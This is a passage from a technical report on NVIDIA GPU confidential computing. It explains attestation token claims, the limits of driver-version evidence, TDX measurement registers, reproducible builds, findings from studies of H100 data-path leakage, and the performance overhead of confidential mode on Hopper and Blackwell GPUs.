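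All of these routes depend on NVIDIA. Intel can use a local verifier instead of sending GPU evidence to NRAS, but this verifier still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate statuses. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a version that runs on a customer's own premises and stores copies of this data. It suits systems with no internet connection, but a stored "good" status can't reflect a later revocation. Customers also need an agreement with NVIDIA to use Trust Outpost.

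When NRAS, the remote service, is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no token for the GPU, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel recommends retrying, and strongly recommends an API key because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee service without one. NVIDIA also collects the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity through NRAS. Its privacy notice for the RIM Service lists the same data, so verifying locally may still reveal the GPU's identity to NVIDIA.

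### Reading a version 3.0 token

NRAS returns a bundle of tokens, with one for the overall result and a separate set of claims for each GPU. The overall token is signed and contains a SHA-256 hash of each set, so if one GPU's claims were changed, they would no longer match their hash. This structure follows RFC 9711, an internet standard for attestation tokens.

Intel publishes one sample with two healthy Blackwell GPUs and another in which one of them fails. The healthy readings below come from the first.

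| Claim | Healthy GPU | What a different reading means |
|---|---|---|
| hwmodel | GB100 | The chip is not the expected type |
| ueid | A 48-digit number | The token describes another GPU |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | 590.48.01 | Another driver release, which may be fine or may be too old |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Another VBIOS release, with the same caveat |
| measres | success | At least one measurement differs from the manifests |
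| secboot | true | Secure boot is off |
| dbgstat | disabled | Debugging facilities are on |
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | true | At least one GPU in the request failed |

**hwmodel** identifies the chip but not the specific product. GB100 is a Blackwell chip that customers rent in products such as the B200, and the H100 and H200 use the same Hopper chip, GH100, with different memory. A customer who pays for an H200 may therefore need the exact product variant in the signed report. A separate claim records whether the verifier supports the GPU's architecture. NVIDIA still describes this claim as true for "AMPERE or HOPPER", but it is also true for the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample, so the description appears to be out of date.

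**ueid** identifies an individual GPU, and its value doesn't indicate whether the GPU is healthy. A relying party can store the value and notice when a later token comes from a different GPU, which could be due to a routine replacement or a move to another machine.

The version claims give the driver and VBIOS versions the GPU is running. They don't pass or fail on their own, so the relying party has to compare them with the versions it accepts. Two other claims record whether the manifests' versions match the GPU's. In Intel's failing sample, both are false for the second GPU, although it has the same driver and VBIOS versions as the healthy GPU. An operator should check these two claims before suspecting the firmware, because a verifier with the wrong manifest will report hash mismatches even on a healthy GPU.

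**measres** gives the result of the measurement comparison. NVIDIA's list for version 3.0 allows "success" and "fail", but the failing GPU in Intel's sample has the value "comparison-fail", which comes from version 1.0. A policy that rejects only "fail" would let this GPU through on that field, so accepting only "success" is safer.

**secboot** refers to the GPU's own secure boot. If it is false, the relying party can't assume that the GPU refused firmware that NVIDIA hadn't signed. Cloud providers also offer a Secure Boot setting for virtual machines, which restricts the drivers that the operating system will load. The relying party can't tell from the token's secboot value whether that setting is on.

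**dbgstat** should read "disabled" in production, because debugging facilities let someone inspect a running chip. A genuine GPU with sensible settings can still have the wrong measurements, as in Intel's sample, where the failing GPU has secure boot on, debugging off and a valid report signature.

The overall result is false if any GPU in the request fails, even if the other seven in an eight-GPU server pass. Intel suggests using the individual claims to find the bad GPU and quarantine it or take it offline. Each service sets its own policy for acting on the result.

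Version 3.0 has no claim that shows whether confidential computing mode is on, so the relying party has to infer the mode from the measurements or check it separately. In the CENSUS tests, the server confirmed before requesting attestation that the mode was on and that the GPU was not in development mode. According to the release notes for driver 580 (NVIDIA, 2025), a GPU in devtools mode will fail attestation. According to the same notes, the GPU counts as ready from the start in this mode, so the driver will accept work that nobody has approved, which is a reason to run the check every time.

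The token also includes the nonce. Intel classes this claim as informational and advises against using it in a policy, but the relying party should still check that it matches the nonce they sent, outside the policy if necessary.

### How the claims changed

According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, NRAS opened in July 2023 with support for the H100. Version 2.0 of the claims followed in October 2024 and version 3.0 in April 2025.

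In version 1.0, the local verifier and the remote service used different names for the same check. The nonce claim was x-nv-gpu-nonce-match in the local verifier and x-nvidia-gpu-nonce-match in the remote service, so a policy for local results would not work on remote ones. Version 2.0 gave both the same names, but it also combined several conditions into single claims. One true-or-false value covered whether the GPU's certificates formed a valid chain, belonged to NVIDIA, were unexpired and unrevoked, and matched the report's FWID, so an operator who saw "false" could not tell an expired certificate from a revoked one.

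Version 3.0 separates these conditions. For each chain, it gives the expiry date, the status, the revocation response, whether that response was fresh and properly signed, and the reason for any revocation. It has separate claims for the FWID and the manifest versions. For GPUs connected through NVSwitch, NVIDIA's switch chip, it can also list the identifiers of the links to the switches.

In version 1.0 tokens, the remote service could list the index of each mismatched measurement, along with the GPU's value and the expected one. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 have no such claim. An operator with a failed version 3.0 token can still get the indexes from NVIDIA's older CC_admin tool.

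NVIDIA's current interface can issue tokens in either version 2.0 or 3.0. A relying party should check the token's version before applying its policy, since a missing claim may only mean that the token is in the other version.

### Certificate holds and supported versions

NVIDIA sometimes lets customers try a driver before its official release. It marks the manifest for such a driver by putting the signing certificate on "certificate hold", a form of revocation that the issuer can later lift. NRAS passed GPUs with these manifests until release 3.3 on 5 December 2024. Since then, it has passed them only if the request includes a header that allows holds.

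The sender of the request chooses that header, and in the passport model the sender is the server being checked. The hospital can protect itself by reading the claim x-nvidia-attestation-warning, which NVIDIA fills in when it finds a hold. The claim is empty for both healthy GPUs in Intel's sample.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential computing mode, along with the status of each manifest. A GPU outside the list may fail attestation simply because NVIDIA has no manifest for its version. NVIDIA tells users to avoid such versions and to report the problem if it persists on a supported one. Unlisted versions can cause other problems too. When CENSUS installed driver 565 instead of the recommended 550, the virtual machine's operating system crashed.

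For driver 580.65.06, released in August 2025, NVIDIA gave these minimum VBIOS versions:

| GPU | Generation | Minimum VBIOS |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | Hopper | 96.00.5E.00.02 |
| H20 | Hopper | 96.00.D0.00.06 |
| H100 and H200 | Hopper | 96.00.D9.00.XX |
| B200 | Blackwell | 97.00.C5.00.xx |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Blackwell | 98.02.81.00.01 |

The numbers are hexadecimal, so D9 is later than D0, and both are later than 5E. A relying party that required the H100's minimum from every Hopper GPU would reject H20s and H800s that NVIDIA supports. The same notes also require local verifier 2.5.0 or later for Hopper and 2.6.0 or later for the Blackwell GPUs.

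According to the matrix, servers running Hopper firmware bundle 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This stops operators from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws, but it also prevents them from rolling back if their GPUs fail after an upgrade.

### False alarms

Hopper GPUs with repaired memory channels are the best documented case of sound GPUs failing attestation. The affected drivers are 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. The title of NVIDIA's advisory gives a range that ends at 550.90.12, so an operator with 550.113 who read only the title would conclude that the failure had another cause. NVIDIA recommends upgrading to 550.127.05 or later and showing the advisory to the organisation's security team if failures occur before the upgrade.

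An operator could also use the advisory as an excuse. It explains why a repaired Hopper GPU might fail attestation, but a failed token doesn't show that anyone repaired the GPU. A customer who accepts the explanation without further evidence is relying on the operator's word. Upgrading the driver and attesting again resolves the question.

Google Cloud warns of another false alarm, in which a GPU fails because of a mismatch at measurement index 9. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. In the meantime, customers should stop the confidential virtual machine completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside it doesn't help. This suggests that the wrong value belongs to some state that survives a guest reboot, but Google doesn't give the cause, and the generic names in the manifests don't show what index 9 measures.

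A failure can also come from the policy. In the NVIDIA forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a user's GPU attested successfully, but the token failed the user's policy on a single claim, x-nv-gpu-vbios-index-conflict. A reply noted that the code used the local verifier and suggested NVIDIA's remote example, which worked. NVIDIA's current list names the claim x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-index-no-conflict, so "true" now means there is no conflict. The thread doesn't establish the exact cause, but a policy written for one set of claim names would fail in the same way on a token that uses another.

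A GPU can fail verification because a manifest's certificate has expired, even when nothing is wrong with its hardware or firmware. In Intel's healthy sample, the GPU's certificates are valid until the end of 9999, but those for the VBIOS manifest expire in October 2027 and those for the driver manifest in December 2027. Unless NVIDIA signs these manifests again, a GPU still running the same versions will then fail. NVIDIA advises operators to move to a newer version when a manifest's certificate expires.

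## What the driver version field proves: tests from 2025

A GPU can pass every check described so far while a modified kernel driver is controlling it. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported this in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The user was studying attestation on Hopper GPUs and had assumed that NVIDIA's driver manifest contained hashes of its kernel modules, the files that make up the kernel driver. While investigating something else, the user compiled and loaded an altered kernel module, and attestation still passed.

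The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. It added, "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." This was one informal test, and the user didn't say what the altered module did differently. But the reply confirms the general point, and CENSUS reached the same conclusion in its study of the H100.

The H100 can hardly check the kernel driver itself, because the driver sits in the private memory of the confidential virtual machine (CVM). Gu and colleagues note that the CPU doesn't let devices read that memory directly. The GPU can hash what arrives on its own chip, but if an altered driver loads the original firmware, the GPU ends up in the same state as before and signs the same hashes.

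The attestation token does not show the difference. Intel's sample token has seven claims about the driver for each GPU. One is the version, 590.48.01, which NVIDIA defines as a string. The other six are about the manifest, including whether the verifier fetched it and whether its signature was valid. Together with a successful measurement result, these claims show that the GPU loaded the firmware NVIDIA shipped with release 590.48.01. The kernel driver could still be a modified copy, or in principle a driver from another release that someone had adapted to load that firmware.

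### What a tampered driver could expose

The kernel driver performs the SPDM key exchange with the GPU, so it has the master secret. Gu and colleagues found that every session key comes from that secret. They listed 44 keys on the H100: six for the GPU System Processor, six for the SEC2 security processor, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data between the CVM and the GPU. CENSUS also counted 44 keys in use, in a key store with room for 112. Even CUDA, which runs outside the kernel, gets its keys from the kernel driver.

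A tampered driver could copy these keys into memory that the host can read. The host already handles the encrypted traffic, so it could then decrypt the hospital's letter on its way to the GPU and the summary on its way back. The driver could also copy the letter directly, because kernel code can read the memory of the programs it serves. Neither attack would affect the GPU's report, which would still be genuine, fresh and correctly signed.

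In research on their own machine, Gu and colleagues showed how much a modified driver can observe. They added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, decoded 1,588 types of command passing between the driver and the GPU, and recorded 4,394 memory transfers during the life of one CVM.

The cloud operator can't rewrite a driver in the memory of a running CVM, so someone has to replace it before it loads. The model company's administrators could do that, since they manage the system from inside. The operator could also do it by editing the virtual machine's disk, if the disk is neither encrypted nor checked for changes.

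### Measurement registers in the CPU quote

Evidence about the kernel driver has to come from the CPU side. An Intel TDX quote, the signed evidence about a CVM, contains five 48-byte measurement registers. The first, MRTD, holds a hash of the CVM's initial contents, mainly its firmware. The CPU's TDX software computes this hash while creating the CVM, and the hash never changes afterwards. Software in the CVM can add to the other four, the runtime registers RTMR0 to RTMR3, but can't overwrite them.

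*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) gives the rule for adding an entry, which is called extending the register:

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old || data)

The two bars mean that the old value and the new data are joined end to end before hashing. Suppose the firmware extends an empty register with the hash of the kernel, and the kernel later extends it with the hash of a program. The final value depends on both hashes and their order. Malicious software that starts later can add more entries, but it can't restore the value the register would have had without the earlier ones. This works only if each stage measures the next one before handing over control.

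The final value doesn't show which entries went into it, so the virtual machine keeps an event log that lists them in order. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, and an altered log produces the wrong final value.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential VMs on public clouds, describes how a TDX machine normally uses the runtime registers. RTMR0 records the firmware's configuration. RTMR1 records the operating system's code, such as the kernel. RTMR2 records the boot parameters and the initrd, a small temporary file system that the kernel uses at start-up. RTMR3 is free for events after boot. This division depends on how the machine starts. Some systems pack the kernel, initrd and boot parameters into one file, called a unified kernel image, and RTMR1 records the whole file.

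AMD's SEV-SNP reports contain a single launch measurement and have no equivalent of Intel TDX's runtime registers. According to Google Cloud, AMD's hardware report covers the hardware and firmware, while evidence about the boot loader and kernel comes from a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip. Google manages that software, so a customer who uses it to check the kernel relies on Google. This difference affects GPU customers because Google Cloud pairs the H100 with Intel TDX but the RTX PRO 6000 with AMD SEV (*Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*).

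### From the measured kernel to the driver file

A matching kernel measurement usually doesn't verify NVIDIA's driver, because the driver is a separate file on the disk that the kernel loads after the firmware has finished measuring. In Google Cloud's instructions, the customer creates the virtual machine, installs the driver and then reboots. This process also rebuilds the initrd, so its measurement would no longer match the value for Google's original image. A customer who wants to check the initrd has to work out the expected value after the installation.

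Enabling the virtual machine's Secure Boot, which is separate from the GPU's own secure boot, is the simplest way to restrict the driver. The system then loads only drivers signed with a key it trusts. Google Cloud recommends this setting for GPU attestation.

Strzelczyk and Eidelman (2025) explain in *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* that Google leaves Secure Boot off by default. GPU drivers are usually not part of the operating system's official distribution, so a machine with Secure Boot on will refuse a driver that the customer installs by hand. They suggest that customers generate their own certificate, sign the driver with it and add the certificate to the image's trusted list. Google offers a script that does this in up to 30 minutes.

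Signing the driver with the model company's own key is a sensible way to keep out malware that an intruder might install later. It protects the hospital much less, because the company could sign a modified driver just as easily as an original one. "Secure Boot on" is therefore good evidence of an official driver only if the hospital also knows which certificates the machine trusts. On TDX, the firmware normally records its Secure Boot settings, including the trusted keys, in RTMR0.

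dm-verity, a Linux feature, protects a whole file system. It divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes until only one, the root hash, is left. The kernel checks every block against this structure as it reads it. If the boot parameters include the root hash and are measured into a runtime register, changing one byte of the driver file on the disk either changes the register or causes the read to fail. The dstack paper lists dm-verity, combined with checks of MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2, as its defence against a tampered operating system image. Because the protected file system is read-only, the driver has to be in the image before the root hash is computed and can't be installed after the first boot.

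The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), also part of Linux, hashes files as the system uses them and adds the hashes to a log. The forum user and CENSUS both suggest IMA or dm-verity for checking the driver. A start-up program could also hash the driver file and extend RTMR3 with the hash before loading the driver. Xing's *tsm-mr*, a set of Linux patches from April 2025, gives the example of recording a container image in a runtime register before running it. Linux 6.16 and later let programs on TDX machines extend the registers by writing to a file. An entry in RTMR3 is only as reliable as the software that wrote it, so the hospital must check the earlier registers first.

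An operator can require a machine to pass attestation before it starts. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that stops the launch and keeps the disk encrypted when attestation fails.

### What CENSUS could reproduce

The most detailed public test of how these components work together is the study CENSUS published in April 2025, after sending a first version to Google and Intel for comment. It used Google Cloud machines with Intel Sapphire Rapids CPUs and H100 GPUs, which Google then offered only in a private preview. Google has since made them generally available, according to its *From clicks to clusters*. Setting up a machine took about 20 minutes, with a script that installed the drivers at first boot.

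To test the registers, CENSUS took Ubuntu's latest 24.04 cloud image, built a unified kernel image for it and started it as a confidential VM. It then extracted the expected values from the event log and compared them with the quote.

| Register | What it normally records | Result in the CENSUS test |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Initial contents, mainly the firmware | Reproduced with Google's tool, without access to the firmware's source code |
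| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration | Not calculated in advance |
| RTMR1 | Operating system code | Exact match |
| RTMR2 | Boot parameters and initrd | Zero |
| RTMR3 | Events after boot | Zero |

CENSUS lists RTMR2 twice when reporting the zeros, and the second is presumably RTMR3. The zeros are harmless. CENSUS expected them because the machine started the unified kernel image directly, without a separate boot loader. RTMR0 is harder to predict, and CENSUS left it out of the test.

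CENSUS considers this strong evidence that customers can calculate reference values in advance. I think that's fair for RTMR1, which covered the kernel, initrd and boot parameters in one hash. The evidence is weaker for the whole set, because nobody in this test showed what the value should be for RTMR0, where a customer would look for the list of trusted Secure Boot certificates.

The test also leaves the GPU driver largely uncovered. CENSUS writes that the GPU firmware is part of the virtual machine's image and therefore of its measurement, and the forum reply says this is "presumably" so. That would be true if the image already contained the driver package and dm-verity or something similar protected it. In CENSUS's set-up, the script installed the drivers after the machine had started, so a measurement of the original image wouldn't have included them.

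Installing a newer driver, version 565, caused kernel panics, in which the operating system stops because of an error it can't recover from. CENSUS concluded that operators should keep strictly to the version in the deployment guide, which was then 550. Google Cloud now recommends version 580 or later of the open kernel modules, so the advice to use 550 is out of date. Keeping to a fixed version is still useful for attestation, because every driver update changes the expected hash of the driver file and of any image that contains it.

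### The parts that stayed opaque

The registers describe the virtual machine, but the software that fills in the quote also has to be sound. CENSUS examined two parts of that software. One is the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that runs outside the virtual machine, receives the machine's measurements and signs the quote. Intel publishes its source code and build instructions. CENSUS compiled it and got the same hash as the version Intel had signed, so an outsider can confirm which code signs the quotes.

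The TDX module is the Intel software that isolates confidential VMs and takes their measurements. The attestation quote includes a hash of the module, called MRSEAM, but CENSUS found no documentation or tools for reproducing that hash and treated it as a black box. The quote's field for the module's signer was empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel is the signer.

Google's virtual firmware falls between these two cases. Google provides a signed copy and a tool that reproduces the MRTD value from it, so customers can confirm that the machine started with Google's firmware. But they can't read the source code to find out what the firmware does. This is a significant gap for the hospital, whose main worry is the cloud operator, because the firmware takes the first measurements after launch.

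CENSUS also pointed out that Intel could re-sign an altered quote. Each processor has a certification key, which vouches for the key that signs its quotes. Normally the holder of a key generates it privately and asks an authority to certify only the public half. Intel, however, keeps a copy of a secret that it fuses into each processor, and its provisioning service can derive the private certification key from that secret, so the certificate chain for the altered quote would still be valid.

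CENSUS calls this malicious and unlikely, and reports no sign that it has happened. Customers have to trust Intel in any case, because any company that runs the root of a certificate system could certify a false key. The extra concern is that a forged quote could carry the real processor's certificate, so a customer would see nothing wrong. CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements themselves, but that wouldn't help against a forger with Intel's keys, who could fill in the expected values.

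### Few projects publish values that others can rebuild

The hospital can learn something from a register value only if it can connect the value to software it has reason to trust. The best way to connect them is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets a byte-for-byte identical file. An auditor could read the code, build it and publish the expected hash, so the hospital wouldn't have to do this itself.

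Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 projects that use TEEs. They succeeded with ten, and three of those needed unpublished information from the developers. They could not test 77 per cent of the projects because the source code or a reference value was missing. Only three projects used TDX, and none of the three was reproducible.

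For one of the three, from the blockchain project Secret Network, MRTD and one runtime register matched the official release, but the other three registers didn't. The researchers doubted that the measuring command was at fault, because they had used the same command on the official files and their own. The developers didn't reply, and the cause is still unknown. This result is less encouraging than CENSUS's, and probably closer to what an outsider should expect, since CENSUS built the machine it measured.

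Wilde and colleagues found the cause for only nine of the 20 projects that they couldn't reproduce from public information. Some builds depended on the folder in which the developer had compiled the code, or on components that nobody had listed. Two projects created a new certificate during every build, so no two builds could match. Of the projects that used tools designed to keep every component the same between builds, such as Nix, 43 per cent were reproducible, against 5 per cent of those with no stated build system. The groups were small, with seven projects in the first, but the difference was statistically significant.

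NVIDIA's driver is subject to the same problems. Customers who follow Google's Secure Boot procedure each sign the driver with their own certificate, and the signature becomes part of the file, so two customers with identical drivers will have different hashes. Google Cloud's instructions also tell customers to install a compiler and the kernel headers before the driver, which suggests that the machine compiles the kernel module itself. If so, the hash of the version 580 kernel driver also depends on the kernel version and the compiler, and a verifier needs a reference value for each combination it accepts.

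### The evidence behind "driver version X"

For "driver version 590.48.01" to mean that NVIDIA's unmodified kernel driver of that release was running, a record needs more than the GPU's report. It should contain:

1. The signed GPU report and the result of comparing it with NVIDIA's manifests, which establish the release of the GPU firmware.
2. A CPU quote from the same session, with debugging off and with accepted values for the TDX module and the virtual firmware.
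3. An event log that reproduces the runtime registers and identifies the kernel, the boot parameters and the trusted Secure Boot certificates.
4. Something that links the driver file to those registers: a dm-verity root hash for an image that includes the driver, a hash of the file taken before it loaded, or a Secure Boot policy that trusts only NVIDIA's or the distributor's keys.
5. For the first two kinds of link, a reference hash for the driver or the image, with the source version, kernel and compiler that produced it.

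The fourth item has to cover every kernel module on the machine, because any module could alter NVIDIA's driver in memory after it loads. A flaw in a genuine module could let an attacker do the same without changing any hashes, so the kernel and driver versions also need checking against known vulnerabilities.

Few records contain all this. A provider with only the GPU report could still label the field accurately, as "GPU firmware from driver release 590.48.01", and mark the kernel driver as unverified.

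## What the trusted execution environment adds and what it costs

The cloud operator may still be able to read the hospital's letter even if the GPU and its firmware are genuine, so a useful record must also show that the GPU was in confidential computing mode when it processed the letter. That entry can be trusted only if the report passes all the other checks, because a counterfeit chip could report any mode.

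### What the mode protects

Most of the GPU's memory is a protected region that the host can't reach. Gu and colleagues describe a further rule that helps keep data there. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has touched the protected region, the hardware stops it from using any other memory, so a program that has read protected data can't copy it into the small unprotected part. The copy engines can move data in and out of the region, but they encrypt whatever they take out.

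Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. Someone who opened the chip package and probed the memory could in theory read the data. NVIDIA does not promise that the H100's confidential computing mode protects against sophisticated physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package this way would probably ruin the chip.

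The host normally controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Host software reaches them through a range of addresses called BAR0. In confidential computing mode, a filter called the BAR0 decoupler, which NVIDIA engineers described in ACM Queue in 2023, hides most of the registers and leaves a limited set for managing the card. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians inspect and repair the machine remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode restricts this controller to general health information about the GPU. It also disables the JTAG debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

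The GPU can't read the private memory of the confidential virtual machine (CVM), so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer in ordinary shared memory. Software in the CVM encrypts the input and puts it in the buffer, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it inside the protected region. The output returns the same way. The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message that no longer matches if someone alters the message. Both ends also count the messages, so an old message sent again fails the check.

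AES-GCM is safe only if no counter value is used twice with the same key, so a long-running system has to change its keys. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's software does this automatically. However, NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580, published the same month, list key rotation as unavailable on Blackwell GPUs and in Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode for Hopper. In Protected PCIe, an operator has to restart the CVM to get new keys. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with full access to the host could meanwhile collect encrypted traffic and try to break it. For a server that runs for months, the time of the last restart is worth recording along with the driver version.

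### Off, on, devtools and ready

NVIDIA defines the settings below for the H100. The host chooses among the first three, and someone inside the virtual machine sets the fourth.

| Setting | Effect | Evidence for a relying party |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Ordinary operation, with no confidential features | Signed GPU report |
| On | All firewalls active, performance counters disabled | Signed GPU report |
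| Devtools | Performance counters open to developers | Signed GPU report, and attestation fails |
| Ready | The driver accepts work | None in the start-up report, which comes first |

According to the documentation for NVIDIA's attestation SDK, a GPU does not become ready automatically after attestation, and the user or the management software has to mark it as ready. This is done with an nvidia-smi command, which Google Cloud tells customers to run again after every reboot. Nothing in these instructions suggests that the command checks for a successful attestation, so a start-up script that always runs it could mark a GPU as ready even after a failed check.

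An administrator can also check the mode by running nvidia-smi inside the virtual machine, which shows "CC status: ON" for a protected GPU. This answer is unsigned and has the same weakness as the tool's other output. A reply in the forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* advises against checking from the host, which the customer has no reason to trust. For security purposes, it recommends periodically attesting the GPU again from inside the guest.

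NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. This is reasonable for checking the GPU's confidential computing mode, which can't change without a reset. Repeating attestation is more useful for settings that software can change while the GPU runs.

### The register scan on an H100

NVIDIA publishes few details of how the mode works, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested it from the position of an attacker who controls the host. Their server had eight H100s and AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP, and they assigned one GPU at a time to a CVM.

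They wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte BAR0 range four bytes at a time, and ran it with the mode off and on. Each run made about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned data fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, which is good evidence that the filter works. However, a zero can mean either that the GPU is hiding a register or that the address never had one. NVIDIA doesn't document most registers, so outsiders can't tell what the 1,042 remaining fields contain. The host presumably needs some of them to manage the card, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain the rest. Their program only read the registers, so the result doesn't show whether the host could still write to any of them.

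### Six data paths

Gu and colleagues then examined the data that passes through shared memory while the GPU works. The host can see and alter this data. Using their modified driver and calls they intercepted from the closed software, they identified six paths it takes.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP, the GPU's control processor | Requests from the driver and replies | Queue positions and message headers |
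| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of data | Timing that depends on size |
| Memory faults | The GPU's error messages | A pointer that moves with each fault |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU as needed | Instructions for moving data | Some queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to wipe freed memory | The orders (readable only) and completion signals |
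| CUDA | Programs, model weights, prompts and results | Unknown |

Commands to the GSP leak information this way. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding information readable, including the positions of the next commands in the queue. Gu and colleagues found an easy way for an attacker to locate the queue. The queue comes with a table of memory addresses whose first entry is the table's own address, so the attacker can scan memory for a page that begins with its own address. A header then gives the size of each command, and an unusually large size is often enough to identify the command's type.

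The host can also change the queue positions. In principle, this could make the GPU run commands in a different order, repeat some, or skip some. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity but do not report carrying it out.

The timing test used the recorded memory transfers, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Blocks of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the timing could tell large transfers from small ones without learning what they contain.

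The scrubbing path has a different weakness. The SEC2 security processor checks a signature on each order to wipe memory, so the host can't alter the order. But SEC2 can only decrypt, so its completion signal is unprotected. A host that forged this signal might make the driver treat memory as wiped before it was, although the study did not test this.

The CUDA path matters most to the hospital because it carries the letter. It was also the only path Gu and colleagues could not assess. They saw the CUDA software call OpenSSL, a common encryption library, but could not follow the data through NVIDIA's closed code. They call their account of how the data travels "reasoned speculation".

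*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a later study by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai, adds some evidence about this path. In a test that moved 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the CPU, a probe on OpenSSL's decryption function counted 17,505 calls, which together handled 8.44 GiB. Practically all of the data therefore seems to have arrived encrypted, at least for bulk transfers on that system. The study was not designed to test security, and it used a newer GPU and driver.

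Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They used drivers 550.54.15 and 570.86.15 and a VBIOS older than the minimum that NVIDIA later set for driver 580, so newer versions may behave differently. NVIDIA had already introduced separate keys for memory scrubbing in the latest drivers the researchers examined. On the five paths they could inspect, the leaks revealed the GPU's activity, such as when it was busy and what kind of operation it was running, but they found no way to read the encrypted data itself.

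### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

Large language models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU link. NVIDIA's first confidential computing releases for the H100 allowed only one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, which requires driver 570 or newer and assigns all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches of a Hopper server to one CVM. Attestation then covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

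Protected PCIe still encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between the GPUs, because NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption for speed. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who could tap the links or switches might read or alter this unencrypted traffic. A record for eight H100s should therefore name Protected PCIe, because "confidential computing: on" could suggest more protection than the server has.

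Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, and a CVM can have up to eight of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described the eight-GPU arrangement in August 2025, but that month's driver still limited each CVM to one GPU, according to its release notes. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink didn't appear in a CVM with eight GPUs. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590.

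| System | GPUs per CVM | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell B200, driver 580 | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Blackwell B200, driver 590 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 does. NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 list memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, which uses external memory chips, so a relying party shouldn't assume it on a B200. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used bounce buffers with driver 590, although NVIDIA plans a direct encrypted connection for Blackwell.

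Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protection from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as available, as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Its Vera CPUs support confidential computing, which NVIDIA lists as unavailable on the earlier Grace CPU. Because the GPU mode needs a CVM, this suggests that a Blackwell GPU hosted by a Grace CPU could not use that mode. NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the Rubin rack, but the measurements below all come from Hopper and Blackwell.

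### NVIDIA's 98 per cent and the independent results

In 2026 NVIDIA reported that inference in confidential computing mode reaches up to 98 per cent of normal performance. Its test ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight language model, on a B300 server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. NVIDIA varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256. It also varied the length of the prompts, which it measured in text tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. (They have nothing to do with attestation tokens.)

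The server lost between 2.0 and 7.5 per cent of its throughput with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and between 1.0 and 3.6 per cent with prompts of 8,192 tokens. Only two of the 14 combinations retained at least 98 per cent of their throughput. The average loss was just under 4 per cent, which is small, but a buyer should plan for that rather than the 2 per cent implied by the headline.

Chrapek and colleagues found something similar on older hardware. They rented an H100 from Microsoft Azure and ran Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, with the serving program vLLM. Throughput was 4.4 to 7.5 per cent lower in a confidential virtual machine than in an ordinary one, and the loss shrank as they increased the batch size and input length. These figures include the overhead of the confidential virtual machine as well as that of the GPU's confidential mode.

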